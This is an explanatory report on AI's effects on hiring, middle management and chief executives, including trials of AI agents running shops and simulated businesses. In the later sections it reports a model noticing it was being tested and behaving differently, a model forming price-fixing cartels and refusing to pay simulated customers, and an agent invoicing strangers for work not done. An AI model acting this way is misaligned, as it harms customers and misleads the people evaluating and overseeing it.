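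Productivity doesn't appear in the formula, so if AI doubles everyone's output, companies need half as many people but eventually still need 2.5 juniors for each senior. At first, though, they have more than enough seniors, so they stop hiring juniors, and the people who would have started work that year become a "lost cohort". As seniors retire, there are too few trained people to replace them. Companies then hire many juniors at once, which may later leave them with too many seniors. Friebel and colleagues find that a large enough shock can make hiring swing back and forth in this way before it settles.

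AI can permanently change a company's shape only by changing how fast people learn. If AI raises the learning rate, *q*, to 15%, there are about 0.8 juniors per senior, and the pyramid becomes a "diamond" with more people in the middle than at the bottom. But AI may also slow learning. Friebel and colleagues cite research in which students with unrestricted access to AI did better at first, then did worse in exams without it. If *q* fell to 2.5%, companies would need five juniors per senior.

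Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, asks how someone who has never drafted contracts could oversee an AI that does. In Human Resources Director's *AI is quietly killing the job that made you a leader* (2026), Walsh suggests that some businesses may have to invest in training people by paying them to do work that AI could do more efficiently.

Few companies have a strong reason to hire and train beginners if their competitors don't. Lambert and Schindler cite a field experiment by Amanda Pallais, which found that giving beginners a job shows other employers how good they are. The beginners can then take a better offer elsewhere, so the first employer gets only part of the benefit. Junior staff used to repay some of the cost of their training by doing simple but useful work. Once AI does that work more cheaply, training them becomes almost entirely an expense,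 and they may leave for a competitor by the time they are senior.

The model also assumes that companies will always need senior people. Drago doubts this, and expects observant companies to stop worrying about future managers once they expect to need few people at any level soon. Companies that do so risk acting too early. If 10% of a company's seniors leave each year and nobody replaces them, half will be gone in about six and a half years. If AI still can't do their work by then, the company will have to compete for a shrinking number of experienced people, having trained none of its own.

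## Managing people by software, from ride-hailing to AI agents

Studies comparing junior and senior staff can't show whether leading people protects a job from automation, because senior staff usually also have more experience. It is more useful to look at the separate parts of a manager's job. Software already does some of them across whole industries, but there is almost no evidence that it can do others.

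| Part of the job | What software does in 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning work | Draws up schedules and hands out jobs | Employer survey |
| Monitoring | Tracks hours, speed, location and the tone of calls | Employer survey |
| Passing on information | Gathers it and sends it to the right person | Test on office workdays |
| Solving problems that workers can't | Answers questions that staff used to take to a manager | Experiments with AI assistants |
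| Hiring | Interviews applicants for entry-level jobs; people decide | Large field experiment |
| Coaching | Gives advice during a task | Experiments in customer service |
| Motivating | Rates people and sets their pay | Short experiments |
| Settling conflicts | Suggests solutions | Almost none |
| Answering for results | Nothing; a person or company is responsible | Law and custom |

### Assigning work and monitoring it

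A ride-hailing app does much of a supervisor's work. It offers each trip to a driver, suggests the route and collects passengers' ratings, and the platform can remove drivers whose ratings fall too low. Researchers call this algorithmic management, and it has spread far beyond taxis. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of such software, from drawing up schedules to tracking tiredness. In the United States, 90% said their firm used software for at least one of these tasks, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

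These figures are weak evidence about AI, because the survey also counted simple programs that only record data. Employers are also more cautious when the software affects someone's pay or job. In the European countries, 69% of firms used software to instruct workers and 67% to monitor them, but only 35% used it to evaluate them. Across all six countries, 23% used it to reward good work and 14% to punish poor work.

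In the survey, 60% of managers said they needed analytical skills, such as interpreting data, more than before, which suggests that the software has so far given them more to analyse. 32% said they had more need of social skills, which should become more important if software takes over the paperwork and leaves managers to lead people.

### Working for an AI boss

*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which ride-hailing drivers and couriers under algorithmic management worked longer hours for less money. The paper's own experiment took place in the video game Minecraft, where each of 382 players had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. The researchers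 randomly assigned each player one of four kinds of manager.

| Manager | Ratings of "advanced" | Average pay per round | Players' motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled player | 46% | 29 cents | – |
| A skilled player advised by AI | 31% | 26 cents | No clear difference |
| AI applying rules set by people | 1% | 18 cents | No clear difference |
| AI trained on people's ratings of recorded games | 1% | 11 cents | Lower |

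Players with a human manager felt unfairly treated when their rating was lower than their opinion of their skill. Players under the rule-based AI minded low ratings less, perhaps because a low score from a program doesn't feel like an insult. The AI also kept players motivated for about 40% less money.

An employer shouldn't expect the same saving. The rule-based AI rated 88% of attempts as intermediate, so the best players earned little more than average ones. In a real company, the best workers could leave. The experiment also lasted only about 40 minutes and didn't allow chat between players and human managers, so the managers couldn't explain a rating or encourage anyone.

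Other experiments have had mixed results. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes one on an online marketplace for small tasks, where people performed equally well and felt equally motivated under AI and human managers. It also describes five studies in which people felt they had lower status when managed by an algorithm, partly because they took this as a sign that their work was simple.

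Assigning work by software can also damage other parts of management. Workers interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (2026) said they now had fewer reasons to talk to their managers, and that people presumed the software's instructions were correct. One said, "I miss the connections I had with managers". Workers had used conversations with managers to ask questions, negotiate exceptions and learn how the workplace ran.

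### AI interviewers

The best evidence that AI can do part of a manager's work comes from hiring. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a written test, then decided whether to make an offer.

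The company's recruiters predicted that the AI would do worse, but 9.73% of the applicants it interviewed got an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by people. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI. However, 5% ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and another 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems.

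People who accepted an offer after an AI interview were 6% more likely to still be in the job a month later. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the workers hired were no less productive. These findings are evidence against the possibility that recruiters were just kinder to applicants they had not met, which should have made the additional recruits worse.

They credit the AI's consistency. When many recruiters ask the same questions thousands of times, differences between recruiters make applicants harder to compare, and the AI reduces those differences. This suggests that AI will take over junior managers' tasks first, because large employers have many people doing the same tasks at once. Consistency probably matters less when a board chooses a chief executive, because it interviews only a few people once a decade and has to persuade the best one to come.

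### Managers as problem-solvers

Passing on information is harder to test, since much of it happens informally. *CoworkerBench* (2026) compares people and AI agents on the same office workdays. On average, the eleven agents passed 95% of technical checks and 74% of organisational checks, while people passed 69% and 53%. When people got something partly right, they had typically missed the time, the recipient or one fact that the other person needed. But agents and people did about equally well on checks that required discretion and fairness, passing 57% and 56%. People had an AI assistant on about two-thirds of these days, so the comparison is mostly between AI alone and people with AI.

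AI that is good at ordinary office work could reduce the need for managers or increase it. The economist Luis Garicano proposed a model in 2000 in which managers exist to solve the problems that workers can't. Workers handle the common cases and pass up the rest, so the people who know most don't spend their time on routine work. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, restate the model and add AI to it. The number of workers that one manager can support is

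*n* = 1 / (*h* × (1 − *z*))

where *z* is the share of cases a worker can solve alone and *h* is the time a manager spends on each request for help, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a case.

Suppose each worker takes one case a day, can solve 60% of them, and asks a manager for help with the rest. If each request takes up a quarter of the manager's day, one manager can support ten workers. If the manager can solve 90% of cases, the team completes nine a day, whereas the same eleven people working separately would complete 6.9. If an AI assistant then raises the workers' success rate to 80%, one manager can support 20 of them, and the company needs half as many managers for the same number of workers.

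Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can work by itself. If it has about as much knowledge as an ordinary worker, it makes routine work cheap, and companies want more people to deal with the cases it can't solve. The most knowledgeable workers become managers, though many of them manage software. If AI has about as much knowledge as an ordinary manager, it can answer workers' questions, and the least knowledgeable managers have to move down into routine work.

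Their pay formula shows who remains useful. They assume plentiful computing power, so the rent for an AI agent equals what it produces alone. Someone who solves a share *s* of cases, and directs agents that solve a share *a*, then earns *n* × (*s* − *a*). The table applies this formula to the example, measuring pay in completed cases.

| Cases AI can solve | Agents per supervisor | Daily pay of a supervisor who solves 90% | Daily pay of a supervisor who solves 99% |
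|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 20 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 90% | 40 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 80 | – | 3.2 |

As AI improves, each supervisor can direct more agents but adds less to what each agent does. By the time AI solves 90% of cases, the first supervisor has nothing to add and would earn more by handling cases alone, while the second has hardly lost anything. In this model, the person at the top is safe longest only because that person knows more than the AI.

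Nobody becomes unemployed in the main version of the model, because it assumes there is more work than people and computers together can do. In a variant where computing power exceeds the work available, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. The model also ranks all knowledge on one scale. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops that assumption, so people and AI can each solve problems that the other can't, and a person can remain worth consulting even if the AI solves more problems overall. Managers in both models only answer questions and never have to motivate anyone or settle a quarrel.

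### Coaching and motivating

Individual managers matter even in companies that standardise most of what they do. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a study of managers who moved between shops at a British and an American retail chain. The chains' practices otherwise stayed the same, so the researchers could measure what each manager added. Managers with high sales per employee also tended to be good at limiting energy costs. The study shows that good managers improve results, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from coaching.

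*Span of Control*, Harter's analysis for the polling company Gallup, found that about 70% of employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were engaged in their work, compared with 25% of other employees. Engaged people may remember feedback more favourably, so this gap probably exaggerates the benefit of feedback. Only 16% of nearly 15,000 employees called their last conversation with their manager extremely meaningful, so an AI coach could be an improvement for most people without being as good as an excellent manager.

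AI assistants already coach customer service staff during conversations, and less experienced staff gain most. The advice covers how to do the task, but not whether to apply for a promotion or what to do about two colleagues who have stopped speaking to each other.

### Cuts to middle management

At American companies, the average number of people reporting to each manager rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025, according to Harter. With the same number of workers, that would mean about 10% fewer managers. The average rose largely because more managers, now 13%, have teams of 25 or more, while the median team stayed at five or six people.

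AI seems to have caused little of this. About two-thirds of the increase in the average since 2013 had happened by 2024, before AI agents could do long office tasks. Amazon, one of the companies removing managers, said it wanted lower costs and simpler oversight. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that senior employment kept growing at firms that adopted AI, although their senior category includes technical experts who manage nobody.

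The remaining managers also don't seem to have more time, as they should if software were taking over their work. More of them report stress and burnout than a few years ago, and they still spend a median of 40% of their time on work other than managing. Gallup found that managers' engagement worldwide fell nine percentage points after 2022, to 22% in 2025. This suggests that companies cut management jobs faster than they reduced the work. Executives may still have cut managers because they expected AI to help later, as some employers seem to have done with junior staff.

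Cost-cutting may remove the parts of a manager's job that machines do worst, so employees can lose a human coach long before AI can replace one. A manager with 12 people instead of six still has to approve holidays and report upwards, and Fortune (2026) argues that coaching and mentoring suffer first.

### Can AI take a team leader's job apart?

Exposure scores count the tasks AI can do, but an employer who wants to automate a task also has to separate it from the rest of the job. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of this separation determines which jobs survive. In a weak bundle, the cost is low, so AI can take over a task and leave the person with a narrower job. In a strong bundle, the tasks depend on each other so much that AI helps the person do them all.

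*The task is not the job*, Garicano's essay in Silicon Continent, explains what makes a bundle of tasks strong, meaning hard to split between a person and AI. Customers' needs may be unpredictable, so an employer can't tell in advance which cases to give to AI. Doing one task may make a person better at another, as when a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan more accurately. Or it may be impossible to tell afterwards whether the person or the AI caused a mistake.

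A strong bundle of tasks can preserve an occupation without preserving most of its jobs, as happened with travel agents. Booking flights was easy to separate from the rest of their work, and their employment is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. The agents who stayed moved to more expensive trips and charged for planning. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average to 99%.

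Garicano thinks managers have a further protection because organisations consist of people who want different things. When an electrician and a plumber both need the same wall on the same day, and the contract doesn't specify the order, someone has to decide. Whoever has to wait is more likely to accept the decision from a person who will be there tomorrow and who the company can dismiss. People also tell a manager they trust things they would never write down. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle acquire this standing, but thinks it would need new legal institutions first.

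For a team leader with 12 customer service staff, scheduling and monitoring are easy to separate from the rest of the job, and many employers have already done so. Interviewing can be separated too, but doing so creates extra work. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI interview as a human-led one, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Someone who has conducted an interview already knows most of what was said. The theory predicts this extra work, but the AI interviews still led to more successful hires.

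Difficult calls are harder to separate from the rest of the work. A manager at a Chinese customer service company told Wu that constantly switching between AI and people would cost too much. Coaching also depends on monitoring, because a leader learns who is struggling, and why, by listening to calls. Whoever has authority over the team still handles disputes about holidays and is responsible for its results.

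The team leader's job is therefore fairly hard to split up, but companies may need far fewer team leaders. Suppose AI takes over tasks that fill 60% of a leader's time, and the time the other tasks take grows in proportion to the size of the team. Each leader can then manage 30 people instead of 12, and a department of 60 needs two leaders instead of five. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, by Gans, shows that bundling can even preserve the top job while eliminating a less expert one. In this example, the department head could take over the disputes and the responsibility, and the company could do without team leaders.

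Many team leaders also got the role because they were the best at the work. In another article, Garicano, Li and Wu argue that hierarchies based on skill make less sense once AI lets someone hired three months ago match a veteran. In Marginal Revolution's *Luis Garicano career advice* (2026), Garicano's example of a job that is very hard to automate is a more senior one, the head of engineering at a factory. That person decides whom to hire, which machines to buy and where to put them, then negotiates the plan with workers and bosses. Each decision affects the others, and much of the knowledge needed exists only in that factory.

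### Managing agents instead of people

Many people predict that everyone in an office will manage AI agents. Companies might then need fewer managers of people. But if managing agents takes the same skills as managing people, they might need more workers with those skills.

In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025), Weidmann, Xu and Deming had each of 249 people lead six teams of three human followers and six teams of AI agents. The teams solved puzzles, such as finding the cause of a fault in a machine, with clues divided so that nobody could solve one alone. The leader had to gather the clues from the others and decide on an answer. The researchers randomly moved leaders between human teams, which let them separate a leader's skill from the followers' skill.

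Leaders made a big difference. Those one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the puzzles, while those one standard deviation below solved 10%. People who led humans well also led AI agents well, with a correlation of 0.81 after adjusting for measurement error. The correlation was still 0.69 when the researchers controlled for intelligence, typing speed and skill at solving such puzzles alone. With both human and AI teams, good leaders asked more questions and said "we" more often than bad ones, but didn't talk more overall.

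Leaders who expressed more positive emotion did better with people but not with AI agents. The puzzles tested only part of leadership, since no follower wanted a pay rise, resented a colleague or had to carry out a decision they disliked. The agents also played human teammates and held clues that the leader lacked. The result shows that getting information out of a team takes much the same skill with people and agents, but it leaves open whether a good manager of agents could hold a human team together.

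Programmers who run several coding agents at once borrow from their experience with staff. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a senior engineering manager drew on experience with junior staff, whose short progress updates had shown whether their approach made sense. Researchers chose an agent for each task based on the agent's "background", meaning the files it had been given, much as they would choose a research assistant.

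AI can also direct AI. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) had a strong model manage a weaker one on programming problems. The manager couldn't open the code and had to rely on the weaker model's reports. Together they solved 62% of the problems, compared with 60% when the strong model worked alone. People still had to design the arrangement. In an early run, the AI manager ordered 317 investigations of one problem and crashed the system, so the researchers limited it to three.

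## Trials of AI as head of a company, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, companies and researchers have tried giving AI the job of chief executive, or a small version of it. These trials provide evidence about whether AI can do the job, but not about whether owners and the law would let it stay in the role.

Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School studied what a chief executive's work consists of in *How CEOs Manage Time* (2018). The assistants of 27 chief executives recorded how their bosses spent their time in 15-minute blocks, day and night, for three months. The companies had an average revenue of $13.1 billion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How CEOs manage time*. The executives worked an average of 9.7 hours per weekday, and they also worked on most weekend and vacation days.

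The chief executives had about 37 meetings a week, which took up 72% of their working time, Associations Now (2018) reports. They spent 43% of their time on priorities they had set at the start of the quarter, 36% on problems that came up, and 11% on routine duties such as board meetings, according to Fortune China (2018). Porter and Nohria think chief executives need so many meetings because they have to give each group direction, win its support and learn what it knows.

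The 27 executives were not a random sample, as BloombergQuint points out, and the time a task takes a person doesn't show how hard it is for AI. But the study shows what a realistic trial should include. Most trials so far have tested decisions about products, prices and stock, and have required little persuasion of people with their own interests.

### A virtual chief executive and a business game

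On 25 August 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon announced that Tang Yu, a "virtual humanoid robot", would be the rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. Tang Yu was to speed up work, act as a data hub and analytical tool for managing risk, and help to develop staff, according to CXOTV News' *NetDragon Appoints its First Virtual CEO*. Most of these are functions of office software. Superpixel adds that Tang Yu had been a vice president since 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released, and would "execute strategic decisions", which is different from making them. It has never been clear what Tang Yu could decide alone or who could overrule it.

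NetDragon's share price is no evidence of how well Tang Yu did the job, though some later news stories noted that the shares had done better than Hong Kong's main index after the appointment. The shares are in the parent company, which kept its human executives and, according to Meta-Guide, earned about half of its 2021 revenue from games. One popular game could move the price more than any change in a subsidiary's management. Nobody can know how the shares would have done with a person in the post.

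In October 2025 Kazakhstan's national wealth fund appointed an AI system, SKAI, as a voting director, according to INSEAD's *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*. Having one vote on the board doesn't test whether SKAI could run the fund.

A business game produced clearer results. Between February and July 2024, the Cambridge start-up Strategize.inc had 344 people run a simulated American car maker. The Day After AI's *AI Takes the Helm* describes them as students from Central and South Asia and senior executives of a South Asian bank. Each round represented a year. Players tried to raise the company's market value as much as possible before a virtual board dismissed them for missing its targets. According to The Lowdown Blog (2024), the organisers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o play and compared it with the two best students and two executives.

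GPT-4o beat the best human players on nearly every measure. Hamza Mudassir and three Cambridge colleagues, quoted in Mwanaspoti's *Can generative AI replace your CEO?*, credit it with designing appealing cars, keeping costs down and responding well to the market. But the virtual board dismissed GPT-4o sooner than it dismissed the students. GPT-4o had pursued growth and profit so hard that it couldn't adapt to the game's shocks, such as the market collapse during the Covid-19 pandemic. The best students had grown more carefully to stay flexible, according to heise's *AI as boss*. Both bank executives made the same mistake as GPT-4o and also lost their posts sooner than the students.

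Four people are too few to represent chief executives, and GPT-4o is now far behind the best models. The game also made the job easier in ways that suit a computer, because it showed results after every round and players never had to persuade anyone in the company.

### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a tiny but real business in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The business had a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The AI agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office chat. Andon's staff filled the fridge and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

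Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused orders for harmful goods, but it lost money. Anthropic reported that when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic's employees, who were almost its only customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but thought better tools and instructions could fix most of the errors.

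Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. The most useful changes were mundane ones that let Claudius always see what it had paid for an item and required it to check prices and delivery times before promising anything.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI "chief executive", Seymour Cash, to set sales targets and stop it from giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop the item's full price. When Claudius asked permission to treat a customer leniently, Cash agreed about eight times as often as it refused. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started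 making money in spite of Cash.

Cash, the boss, ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. This fits Garicano's model of management, in which a boss who can solve only the problems that workers can already solve adds nothing. A third agent, which only designed and ordered branded goods, helped more than Cash did.

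People still delivered the stock and got the agents out of awkward deals. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them too generous for business. Wall Street Journal reporters testing a machine of their own talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### A shop, a café and a simulated vending machine

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop run by an AI agent called Luna. Luna was given $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. It chose the goods, set the prices and hired the staff, but it made mistakes with the staff's schedules. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that it also made mistakes with the stock. Luna told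 KTVU it could make a profit within three months, which Andon's founders thought unlikely. They said Luna could do each task in running a shop, but that making a profit might take something more strategic.

The shop was still losing money in September, although its staff were content (Schäfer, *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*). In August Luna had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder before it acted, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna told Sherwood News that it has human advisers at Andon Labs, so it doesn't run the shop entirely alone.

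Business was better at a Stockholm café that Andon handed to another agent, Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers only the café's first weeks, when curiosity probably brought in many of the customers.

AI does far better in simulated businesses. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It must find suppliers, some of whom cheat or go out of business, and handle customers who demand refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515, and the best score had been rising by about $822 a month. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached $16,484, according to *AI Runs a Vending Machine for a Year* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan.

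Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on most other tests, came twelfth, with $9,628. It recognized that it was in a test and recalled details from the paper describing the test. When a supplier went bankrupt, it treated this as a possible trap. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, and it bargained poorly and so paid 40% more than it needed to for the same goods. Andon thinks this caution explains only part of the low score.

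Models that suspect a business is imaginary may also behave worse. In Andon's simulations, the earlier Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to NeuronFeed. Slides published by AI Engineer (2026) show that Fable 5 cited customers being simulated as a reason not to pay them. A real chief executive who fixed prices could go to prison, so a high score in a simulation may reflect conduct that no company could allow.

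### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three leading models had to think of their own businesses and run them with real money. Each model started five businesses, each with $1,000, a bank account, a website and email. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, the main rules were that the agents could not send unsolicited messages, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

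| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even excluding the cost of running the models. Astra came first by doing very little, spending only $65 per business on advertising and turning customers away because it read the delivery rule too literally. Andon judged that Astra's decision to hold back was based more on pessimism than on data, according to Xinzhiyuan's *AI Opens 15 Real Companies* (2026).

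Claude's businesses, which sold things like funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, were closer to success than the table suggests. About 1.7% of people who clicked on their advertisements bought something, compared with a typical 4% for businesses that people run. At 4%, the same advertising would have brought in about $1,640 instead of $698. If the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil, Claude's total loss would have fallen from about $1,010 to $70. No people took the same test for comparison, and few could start a business and make a profit within 77 hours.

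Trials with fewer rules went worse. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that had 24 hours to expand an existing phone app. The app gained five users and no revenue, and the trial lost $447. In September 2026, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* described a trial that gave seven models $300 and a computer each, with instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing and cost nearly $3,200, mostly for computing. One was idle for more than 40 hours in a row. Another billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, though the researchers cancelled the invoices immediately.

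### Dozens of agents under one researcher

AI agents can be much better at organising large projects when the goal is exact. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in the language Lean in 11 days, under one researcher.

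People supplied the most important direction before the project began. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents had a fixed goal and a known route to it. But one person can't have supervised much of the work in detail, so the agents must have handled most of the everyday coordination themselves. If three dozen agents worked around the clock for 11 days, they put in about 9,500 hours. A researcher working ten hours a day would have had 110 hours, or about 40 seconds for each hour of an agent's work.

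Lean largely made this possible, because it rejects any step that doesn't follow, however many agents accept it. Claudius and Seymour Cash had nothing similar to stop them from agreeing on a bad idea. A proof also divides into parts with exact statements, so one agent can rely on another's result without knowing the proof. A company's sales plan depends on what its engineers can build, what its rivals do and whether its staff believe in it, and no program can check it in advance.

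### Why running a company is hard to learn

These differences are the basis of the argument that AI will become capable of top leadership late. The argument starts with a shortage of examples to learn from, because there are only a few thousand very large companies, each has one chief executive at a time, and much of a chief executive's work happens in conversations that nobody records.

The results are also slow and depend heavily on luck. Suppose one chief executive would raise a company's annual growth by δ percentage points more than another, and chance moves growth up or down by about σ points in a typical year. For the difference to be twice as large as the likely error in the average, the number of years needed is

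*n* = (2σ / δ)²

If the better of two executives adds two percentage points to a company's annual growth and chance moves it by ten, it takes 100 years to tell them apart. A model learning from a single company's results would need as long to learn which of two strategies was better.

Practice is also hard to get, because nobody can restart a real company and few owners would let a beginner risk ruining one. Simulations avoid both problems, but the value of their lessons depends on how realistic their customers and competitors are. Chess programs play against copies of themselves to learn how to handle rivals who react, which works because the rules of chess are completely known. In business, however, a rival might answer a price cut with a lawsuit, a merger or a better product, and a strategy that succeeds may stop working once others copy it.

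One reply is that people face the same difficulties. Most new chief executives have never held the post before, and even long-serving ones make only a few very large decisions. Erdil predicted that AI would automate parts of high-level management early because people are bad at it and differ widely in skill. On this view, AI only has to learn more from scarce evidence than people do, and it has been trained on far more business history than any person has read.

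AI can also pool experience in a way that people can't. If copies of one model ran 100 comparable companies, they could gather 100 years of results in one year. This could start with small businesses. In *Vending-Bench*, Andon's co-founder Petersson (2026) describes turning the records of the company's real shops and cafés into tests that models can repeat. It is uncertain how much of what a model learned from running a shop would apply to running a car maker. People do move from smaller businesses to larger ones, but they bring decades of experience dealing with other people, and boards choose them from among those who did well in smaller jobs.

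The trials can't settle this argument yet, because the AI agents mostly failed at tasks with quick feedback. An agent can find out within hours that customers aren't clicking on an advertisement, and it needs no experience to see that selling a cube for less than it cost loses money. Better memory and firmer instructions might fix many of these errors within a year or two. Until they are fixed, trials can't show whether a model that runs a shop well can also decide whether a car maker should close a factory.

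## Whether people keep the top posts once machines can do the work

Even if AI becomes able to lead a large company as well as a good chief executive, companies may keep humans in the job. AT&T kept telephone operators for decades after machines could match them, mostly for practical reasons. Chief executives have more protection than operators had, because the law, the company's owners and public opinion may all favour a human leader.

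### What company law requires

American law requires companies to have human directors, but not a human chief executive. Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, which applies to the many large companies incorporated in that state, has the board manage or direct a company's affairs and requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being. California and Nevada also require directors to be natural persons, according to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*, and Nevada sets a minimum age of 18. But no law requires a company to have a chief executive, as the corporate governance lawyer Charles Elson told Colvin (2023) in *A.I. might have what it takes to replace the C-suite*.

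A Delaware company could therefore leave the post empty and have its directors act on an AI system's advice. The directors, most of whom now do the job part-time, would still be responsible for the company's direction. German law is stricter because the management board, which runs a public company from day to day, must also be made up of humans.

British law leaves more room for AI on company boards. Until 2006, Britain let companies serve as directors of other companies without restriction, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2017). The *Companies Act 2006* requires at least one human director but lets any legal person, including a company, fill the other seats. An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't be a director, but a company with a seat could vote as an AI system recommends. On a board of three, two such companies could outvote the only human.

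These rules could also change. Daeenabi argues in the Hastings Law Journal that American companies should be free to appoint AI directors alongside human ones, and that the reasons for requiring humans are largely historical. American companies can choose the state in which they incorporate, so one state could weaken the rule nationwide by dropping it. Kazakhstan's wealth fund has already given an AI system a vote on its board.

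### Who answers for an AI's decision

Nobody can imprison an AI system, so someone else has to answer for what it decides. When outsiders are affected, that is usually the company using the system. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave them wrong information about a discounted fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

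Colvin notes that the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the United States must each certify that its annual report contains no untrue statement of a material fact. An officer who knowingly signs a false certificate can go to prison. This gives companies a strong reason to keep people in these posts, but it doesn't require the officers to have made the decisions that the report describes.

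Liability could even encourage executives to defer to AI. If an AI system has a good record, an executive who loses money after rejecting its advice may have a harder time defending the decision than one who loses the same amount after following it.

### Owners who would have to replace themselves

People in top posts often help decide whether AI replaces them. ITPro's *It's all fun and games until AI comes for your job* says chief executives are unlikely to lose their posts to AI, largely because they have an interest in keeping their own jobs while cutting staff to save money. That interest matters most when an executive also controls the shareholders' votes.

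Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows how such control can work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the three kinds of share that matter most for control.

| Share | Who holds it | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public, among others | 49.9% of the vote, however many shares exist |
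| Class F, a single share | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything |
| Class T, a single share | A trust with up to five trustees | Elects most of the board |

The Class F share alone gives the founders a majority of the votes. Their control doesn't depend on their wealth, because the share pays nothing and new shares can't dilute it. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their holding and could give away 98% without losing a say. Wise (2026) concludes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that nobody will be able to outvote the seven founders, who include the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

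That doesn't make Amodei's own job secure. Boards appoint and dismiss chief executives, and the trust chooses most of Anthropic's board. Amodei also needs other founders' support to use the Class F share. If most of them can't agree, its votes are cast in proportion to the public's, and the share disappears once the number of founders at the company has stayed below three for 90 days. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, since they and the employees together can overrule the trust, but expects the trust to take over if enough founders leave.

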